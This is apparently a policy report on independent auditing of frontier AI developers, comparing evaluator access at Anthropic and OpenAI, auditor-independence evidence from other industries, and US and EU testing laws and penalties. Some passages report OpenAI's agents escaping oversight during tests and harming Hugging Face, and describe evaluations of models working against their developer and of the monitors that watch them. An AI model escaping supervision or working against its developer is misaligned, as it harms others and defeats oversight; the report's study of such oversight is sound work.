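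Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator, according to UA.News. SecureBio and others in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and don't need permission to publish. METR is so far the only one in the top tier. In November, OpenAI agreed on separate terms with each of its four assessors. The terms for Apollo Research are the most detailed, and Mowshowitz quotes many of them.

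| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
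| Publication | Without Anthropic's approval | Two reports, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess |
| Redaction | Limited categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo will assess the claims that training didn't reward OpenAI's models for working against their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. METR also expects to assess the monitors that watch OpenAI's models.

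Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule will keep some false rumours out of the reports. But if an engineer mentioned a failed test whose logs no longer exist, Apollo couldn't report the failure unless OpenAI confirmed it.

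Von Arx complained that none of OpenAI's assessors could read its internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. A pilot can reasonably start small, but OpenAI's reply doesn't explain how this one meets Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access".

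Anthropic's terms are better for an auditor, though accounts of them differ. In October, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR could publish without prior approval, subject only to limited redactions. But METR wrote in its November assessment that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic justified its heavy redactions by saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Older terms may explain the difference, since the assessment took 11 weeks and METR must have started it well before the October announcement.

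METR secured the right to say whether its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing. An evaluator with deeper access sees more secrets, so the developer has more reason to redact. Readers should therefore check both what an evaluator saw and how much of it the developer removed.

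METR's arrangement with Anthropic probably ranks somewhat above AAL-2 on the scale of assurance levels. It falls short of AAL-3, which requires a relationship of several years and authority to examine anything. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor should also be able to interview staff across several departments, and OpenAI controls whom Apollo can meet.

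### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The dispute over the dismissals is relevant to whether an auditor can learn anything from interviews.

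Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said talking to METR had been his job. He believed OpenAI actually dismissed him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang wrote that employees would now fear dismissal if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

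On 8 October, the three published a letter asking OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR.

OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its 9 October statement that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI did not say what the breach was, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter about monitoring and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

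Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their belief isn't evidence about what happened, and neither side has published documents that would settle it. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, but it can also use secrecy rules as a pretext. OpenAI named METR as an assessor in November, so the fear that it would drop METR was wrong, or at least exaggerated.

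Whichever account is true, the effect on other employees is the same. According to CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An auditor can reduce this fear by agreeing with the company beforehand, in writing, which subjects employees may discuss and through which channels. The company should not discipline employees for following the agreement, and someone outside the employee's chain of command should investigate any alleged breach. OpenAI's list of approved employees gives some protection to those on it, because they know they may talk, but none to an engineer who has seen something worrying and isn't on the list.

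### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor's independence also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. In an experiment covering 473 plants, researchers randomly put 233 under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

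The new rules changed the auditors' incentives. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose a lenient one. Every auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

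Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the back-checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

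Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest drop relative to the normal variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were also most at risk of the regulator's heavier penalties.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the back-checks, or the back-checks might have been enough by themselves.

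### Shopping for credit ratings

The evidence from credit ratings comes from a few large firms, which is closer to the situation in AI. Bond issuers usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay, and they can approach several agencies and use the rating they like best.

A change in who pays for ratings seems to be enough to change them. Until 1974 Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings, while its rival Moody's had already begun charging issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it. After it too began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose mainly for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in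 higher fees.

Evidence of ratings shopping itself comes from the complex mortgage-backed securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, and that their downgrades were more severe. This is consistent with issuers consulting several agencies and publishing only the most generous rating.

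Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) reached a different conclusion in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of collateralised debt obligations, which bundle many debts into one investment. The parts that got the top rating from both big agencies defaulted more often than those that got it from only one. If shopping had been the whole problem, the parts with two top ratings should have defaulted less often. The study found instead that an agency adjusted its ratings upwards when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. The agencies were catering to issuers, so a second opinion gave investors little protection.

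Catering is the more worrying possibility for AI. An assessor can discourage shopping by asking a developer for every evaluation it commissioned, including the unfavourable ones. That won't help if all the evaluators have softened their methods to compete with the most accommodating one. The assessor would have to compare the methods over time and look for thresholds that rose or tests that became easier without a technical reason.

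### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators have incentives similar to those of pollution auditors. California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Because there are so few frontier developers, an evaluator has more reason to avoid upsetting a client than a pollution auditor had. Losing one of five equal clients cuts income by 20%, compared with 2% for losing one of 50.

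But paying evaluators from a central fund wouldn't remove this fear. Gujarat's plants had to be audited, but most AI evaluators get access because a developer invites them. Even METR, which takes no money from AI companies, needs those invitations. Central payment would help much less with AI evaluations than it probably did in Gujarat unless a law or binding contract also guaranteed access.

Assigning auditors at random is harder when there are few of them. If only four organisations can audit a frontier developer, a random draw will select last year's auditor a quarter of the time, and perhaps only one of the four knows enough biology. Whoever runs the process could hold a separate draw for each hazard among the organisations qualified to assess it. If only one qualifies, the draw is pointless, and the money would be better spent training a second.

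Back-checking probably transfers best to AI evaluations. A second evaluator could reread a random sample of transcripts, repeat some of the tests and compare results. In Gujarat, the engineers could find the true pollution level by measuring the same chimney again. Repeating an AI test, however, shows only whether the first evaluator ran it honestly and competently, not whether a better test would have found a dangerous ability. Giving evaluators models with deliberately hidden abilities, as suggested earlier, could help check that.

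Finally, Gujarat had a regulator that could punish the plants. Without one, honest reports might not have reduced pollution. An honest report about an AI developer may likewise achieve little if no customer, insurer or regulator acts on it.

### Who should appoint and pay the auditor

At present the developer often does both. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which it justifies by the urgency of the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each. That is far more than METR has raised from donors, so payment by developers can expand the field quickly. The main objection, as in Gujarat, is that auditors will avoid offending the company that hires them.

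In their September 2026 letter, the researchers asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and that no payment depend on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears to fail the first condition because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. Funding evaluators through donations doesn't fully settle doubts about independence either. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to the same article.

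A pooled fund would put an intermediary between the developer and the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, even $10 million would buy up to ten AAL-2 audits. Anthropic also says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

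The main objection to a pooled fund is that the developers might control it together. No single company could dismiss an auditor, but all of them would benefit from lenient ones, and any of them could threaten to stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money. Developers would have less control over the fund if contributions were compulsory and they had no seats on the committee that chooses auditors.

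Under state assignment, a public body would decide who audits whom, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a similar system, with a board assigning rating agencies to certain complex securities. Congress asked for a study instead, and the system never came into force. State assignment would prevent developers from shopping for auditors, and the state could require developers to admit the auditor. The main objection is that officials may lack the expertise to match auditors to hazards, or may choose auditors who suit the government of the day. Choosing at random from a published list of qualified organisations would reduce the risk of political bias, though somebody would still have to decide who is on the list. California's new registry of evaluators could be a starting point.

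The fourth model does not change how auditors are paid, but adds a body to oversee them. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The government would approve the new body's standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Congress created the accounting board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions from the company in consulting fees and had overlooked signs of fraud.

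The main objection to this model is that an overseer of very few auditors may be unwilling to ban one. If only two organisations can test for loss of control and the overseer disqualifies one, the other has a monopoly and no developer can get a second independent evaluation. The overseer would need milder penalties, such as fines, closer supervision or a public correction.

Combining pooled payment, assignment by someone other than the developer, and back-checks by an overseer would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. The first two need legislation or an agreement among competitors, but back-checks need only one willing developer and a donor. The donor could pay a second evaluator to recheck a random tenth of an embedded team's transcripts, as long as the developer agreed not to choose which tenth.

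## What laws require and what penalties they set

A developer can refuse back-checks and other outside testing unless a law or contract requires it to accept them. The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the main laws on frontier AI that directly requires developers to test with up-to-date methods. American states have mostly required developers to publish what they do, although Illinois will also require yearly audits from 2028.

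To compare these regimes, an assessor can ask whether tests must be up to date, whether an outsider must do any of the testing or checking, who enforces the rules, and what neglect costs. These are the answers to the first three questions:

| Regime | Must tests be up to date? | Must an outsider test or audit? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Yes, and developers must update their reports after major changes | Yes, for each severe risk, with two exceptions | The European Commission's AI Office |
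| California, SB 53 | Only if the developer has promised it | No, but the developer must describe its use of outsiders | The attorney general |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No, they regulate auditors that developers choose to hire | A state agency, which checks the auditors |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Only if the developer has promised it | No | A new state office and the attorney general |
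| Illinois, SB 315 | An audit every year from 2028 | Yes, an independent auditor | The auditor, in the first place |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | Companies have pledged to use one | Nobody who can compel them |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The licensed assessors would judge | Yes | The US Commerce Department |

### Duties to test and duties to disclose

A developer that has never tested whether its model would escape supervision has broken the law if the law requires that test. If the law only requires the developer to disclose its tests, it can comply by publishing an accurate report with no such test in it. A law can also require a developer to keep its own promises, and then whether skipping the test breaks the law depends on whether the developer promised to run it.

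SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, combines the last two approaches. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature states in the preamble that it intends to create more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Assessors can't fill in an evaluation record without disclosure, but a developer can meet its duty to disclose by truthfully reporting an out-of-date test.

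### The European Union's testing duty

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to carry out and document adversarial testing.

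Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter sets out the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only that chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond ordinary good practice, so a saturated set of hacking puzzles would be hard to defend. Even if its tests were good, a signatory must update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks has weakened. Reasons include further training, new tools, a serious incident, or new research that undermines the earlier tests. If the signatory is changing the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before it releases the changed model. It must also update the reports on its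 most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or another exception applies.

Besides testing the model themselves, signatories must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate it for each systemic risk. Of the regimes in the table, this one comes closest to requiring two evaluations per hazard. A signatory may go without an outside evaluator if it searches early and can't find a qualified one, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Since few organisations can test for loss of control, signatories may need this exception fairly often.

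The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. The new model's scores on quick benchmarks must be no more than negligibly higher, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it riskier. If the benchmarks were saturated, a much more capable model could easily meet the first condition. The code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks to prevent this, but someone still has to check that the benchmarks used meet that standard.

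That job falls to the AI Office, which receives the developers' reports. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules with fines. It can demand documents and access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and the office will need them if it is as short of capacity as Founders Pledge claims. No fine under the new powers appears to be public so far. The powers are four months old, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

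### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. It must also publish a report that includes the results of its safety assessments before it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

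The developer has to describe in its framework how it tests for catastrophic risks and how it uses outside assessors, but it chooses the tests and doesn't have to use outside assessors at all. It also explains there how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Google released its Deep Think update six weeks after the law took effect, and Google's own definition of a substantial change probably largely determined whether the update required a new report in California.

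The law covers only catastrophic risk, which CalMatters summarises as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage or theft. It does not cover a developer's tests for discrimination or for harm to children.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Its sponsors removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, the maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million, and developers no longer have to publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. They send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential, so a watchdog can't tell whether those assessments are up to date.

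Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) makes a large developer liable if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty for breaking a framework is the most likely to apply to an out-of-date evaluation. If a developer promises in its framework to run new tests after every major round of training and then skips them, the attorney general can sue. A developer that promised only to retest "as appropriate" would be much harder to penalise, and Stelling and colleagues found many phrases of that kind.

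New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53, requiring frameworks and transparency reports but not specifying which tests developers must run. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. If that office hires people who can read test logs, New York might check developers' reports more thoroughly than California does.

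### Rules for auditors

The two laws that California passed in September 2026 regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organizations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows a company to pay its assessor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also plan for suspending an organization over conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

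Each designated organization will report every year on its methods and changes to its funding. Readers could see from these reports whether its tests are becoming easier, although the organization may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered the agency to publish the criteria for designation by 1 May 2027, eight months before the law's deadline, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

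AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. From 2029 they will have to register before selling such audits in California. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that they may not review their own earlier work or take a job in which another interest would be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Accenture's business promoting Anthropic's tools would at least raise the question of whether it could meet these rules. But an embedded evaluation may not count as a covered audit, because it is meant to assess risk, not compliance with state law.

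Compliance is also a fairly low standard for now, because an auditor could confirm that a developer had published every document SB 53 requires without learning anything about the quality of its tests.

SB 813 gives developers a reason to hire an auditor voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Mondaq suggests that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability this way. But if the auditor reported that a test was out of date and the developer released the model anyway, the audit could help the person suing.

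Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. From 2028, major frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, though they may release several models between audits. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework will also have little to check if that framework promises little.

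### How the laws would treat Larkfield

Suppose that all these laws are in force and that Larkfield, the invented developer, is large enough to be covered by all of them. It tested its model for sabotage in May, trained it further in July and released it in September without publishing a new result.

The European code would have required Larkfield to account for the July training before the release and, unless an exception applied, to get an outside evaluation for loss of control. Larkfield's three biology tests share one scaffold, but they could still satisfy the outside evaluation requirement because a contractor, Tern, ran them, provided that Tern is qualified and independent. Even the strictest law therefore doesn't guarantee more than one independent result from outside the company.

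In California and New York, Larkfield could truthfully say that it ran the test in May on an earlier version. It would risk a penalty if its framework had promised a retest, or if the company had implied that the May result covered the released model. SB 813 would let Larkfield hire a state-approved assessor but wouldn't require it to. In Illinois, the auditor might find the problem during the annual audit, but if that took place in June, customers would already have been using the model for nine months.

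### California's November proposals

On 18 November 2026, Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the Government Operations Agency prepared with advice from four outside experts. Its recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature enacts them.

The most important proposed change would add a duty to test. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Covering the earlier stages matters because SB 53 mostly ties its public test reports to deployment, and a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

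The report also recommends that the state license verification organizations and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. It recommends only that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, much as the researchers did in the Gujarat experiment. The state could therefore adopt licensing while companies go on choosing their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reported.

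Several other recommendations would give assessors more information. Companies would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, so outsiders would learn sooner about events that make a test out of date. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, so Larkfield's contractor could report a missing test result with less to fear.

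Legislators could propose bills from 7 December. Jefferson Public Radio reported that about three-quarters of Californians in a spring survey wanted the government to require testing of advanced models, so public opinion seems favourable. In the statement that CalMatters quoted, governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" but didn't mention compulsory audits.

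### Would a surcharge discourage audits?

The report also suggests a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge would raise the price of audits, even though the state wants companies to buy more of them. CalMatters gives no rate, so the effect is hard to predict.

With a 10% surcharge, a rate chosen only for illustration, a $1 million audit would cost $1.1 million. The extra $100,000 is unlikely to change the decision of a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but it could matter more to a smaller developer with a fixed budget. A developer with $3 million to spend could buy three audits without the surcharge but only two with it, leaving $800,000 unspent.

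The effect would be mainly on voluntary audits, because a company must buy compulsory ones whatever they cost. The voluntary audits may include the second independent evaluation of a hazard.

A surcharge on fees would also treat evaluators unequally. It would make a commercial evaluator more expensive but would not apply to METR doing the same work, because METR takes no payment from AI companies. Companies could also avoid the surcharge by giving evaluators free credits, unless the law counted credits as fees. The Next Web reported that OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free credits for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

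The surcharge also might not raise much. If five developers each paid $5 million a year in audit fees, a 10% surcharge would bring in $2.5 million, which is very little to fund a large computing service. The state could instead charge frontier developers according to their revenue or computing power. If it prefers a surcharge on audits, it should exempt audits beyond the legal minimum.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

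NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the White House accord of September 2026 is nonbinding. A company that broke its pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator would therefore pay no fine under the accord, but it might still face a claim of deception if it had told customers it was keeping the pledge.

A much stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

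The bill doesn't prescribe a testing method, so assessors could replace a saturated test without waiting for Congress. The government could revoke an assessor's licence if its work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach and campaigns for it, praised both features but wanted the government to be able to act earlier. Earlier action could help when an evaluation is out of date, because it might hide a serious danger but nobody could show from the old result that a catastrophe was imminent.

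The bill could also weaken state laws. Trahan's office said the federal government would take over the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Illinois might then lose its mandatory audits before the first one took place. But Trahan was rewriting the bill by the end of November, and the new version would override only less strict state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It would also add audit requirements for developers that use AI to help build new models.

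Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. He had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, which probably makes Trahan's version more likely to pass Congress but may not help get it past the president.

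### Has anyone paid for inadequate evaluation?

No frontier developer appears to have been legally penalized for safety evaluations that were out of date or lacked independence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI involves testing, but it mainly concerns the harm OpenAI's agents did during tests and the company's public statements about its controls.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He claims that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office says that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its experimental tests, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated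 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). NPR reported that he is also seeking monetary damages.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. NPR also reported that OpenAI had admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. That admission may help the state's case.

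If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to run dangerous tests safely. A judgment might not specify how often to test or whether to bring in a second evaluator. But the reasoning behind the claim about misleading the public could also make a developer liable for advertising a model as tested when it had tested only an earlier version.

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model couldn't. The dispute therefore depended partly on whether those tests were good enough. No penalty appears to have followed.

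In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a private lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who killed himself allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week. Even if they prove this, they will have to persuade a court that the rushed testing contributed to their son's death. Anyone suing over an out-of-date test would similarly have to show what a proper test would have found and what the developer would then have done.

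### How large the fines are

The European Union can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American fines are fixed amounts for each violation.

A 3% fine under the AI Act is based on annual turnover, but companies often quote a run rate instead, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. The run rate exceeds turnover when a company is growing quickly. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, while its run rate had passed $20 billion by the end of the year. A 3% fine in 2026 would therefore be about $390 million, rather than the $600 million calculated from the run rate.

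| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.008% |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.008% |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.023% |

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI, with revenue of $13 billion a year, took in that much about every 40 minutes. If a court found ten violations, the maximum would be $10 million, or less than 0.1% of the year's revenue. For a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine would be a heavier burden, at about 0.2% of annual revenue.

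The European maximum is also a smaller share of current revenue when a company grows fast. If a developer's revenue has tripled since the year used for the calculation, a 3% fine equals only 1% of its current revenue. The Commission can set a fine below the maximum, and must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice.

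A proposed California ballot initiative on frontier AI companies would allow penalties of up to 20% of a company's revenue from the state, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). If a company had $13 billion in revenue and earned a tenth of it in California, the maximum penalty would be $260 million, or 260 times the limit for a single violation of SB 53.

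Whether these fines would change a developer's behaviour depends partly on what compliance costs. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit, which might catch selective reporting, costs $1 million or more. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is therefore no more than the price of an audit that might have prevented the violation.

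## Capital requirements tied to safety testing

A fine comes only after someone has proved a violation, and the largest American fines are tiny compared with a big developer's revenue. Under bank regulation, a bank that measures its risks badly automatically has to hold more capital, even if it hasn't committed a violation or lost any money.

A capital requirement makes a firm fund itself with a minimum amount of money that can absorb losses. Regulators set the minimum higher when the firm's risks are greater or less well measured. For a bank, this money comes mainly from shareholders, who don't have to be repaid if its trades go wrong. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so a bank has a reason to keep the requirement down by measuring its risks well. The Basel Committee agrees on international standards, and national supervisors such as the US Federal Reserve implement them.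 Some of these standards address problems much like outdated tests and reliance on a single evaluation.

### Models that fail their back-tests

A bank can get permission to use its own risk model to calculate the capital it needs for its trading. Each day the model produces a figure that the bank's loss should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank later compares this figure with its actual gain or loss, which is called back-testing.

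Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the bank counts its "exceptions", the days out of the past 250 trading days when it lost more than the model's figure. An accurate model should have two or three. The capital charge is roughly the 60-day average of the model's estimate of a severe loss, times a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital if the average estimate is $100 million |
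|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | $150 million |
| 5 | 1.70 | $170 million |
| 6 | 1.76 | $176 million |
| 7 | 1.83 | $183 million |
| 8 | 1.88 | $188 million |
| 9 | 1.92 | $192 million |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | $200 million |

If a model has ten or more exceptions, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use it. Each trading desk has its own test, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to use the regulator's standard formula, however well the other desks have done.

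An accurate model can have several exceptions by chance. The Basel Committee calculates that it would have exactly five in 6.7% of 250-day samples, and five or more in about 11%. Some banks with accurate models therefore have to hold extra capital, but an accurate model would reach ten exceptions only about once in 4,000 samples.

If a bank can't produce its risk model's figure or its own profit or loss for a given day, that day counts as an exception. This is probably the detail most worth copying for AI. A developer that couldn't show the date or result of a test would be treated as if its model had failed, so it would gain nothing by losing the records.

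For an AI developer, an exception would be the discovery of a danger that testing should have caught but didn't. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent might count as one. A bank learns its profit or loss every evening, but a developer learns about a missed danger only if somebody looks for it. If the multiplier depended only on known misses, a developer could keep it low by discouraging outsiders from looking.

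A regulator could avoid this by requiring a fixed number of checks each year, using models with deliberately hidden abilities. With 20 checks, a developer whose tests miss a tenth of hidden abilities would have at least one miss 88% of the time, and a developer whose tests miss only a hundredth would still have one 18% of the time. The regulator should therefore respond to a single miss with more checks before imposing a large penalty.

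### Risks with too few recent prices

A bank's model also needs recent data. It contains many "risk factors", the market rates and prices that affect the value of what the bank holds. To keep a risk factor in the model, the bank needs enough real prices for it, from trades or binding quotes rather than valuations.

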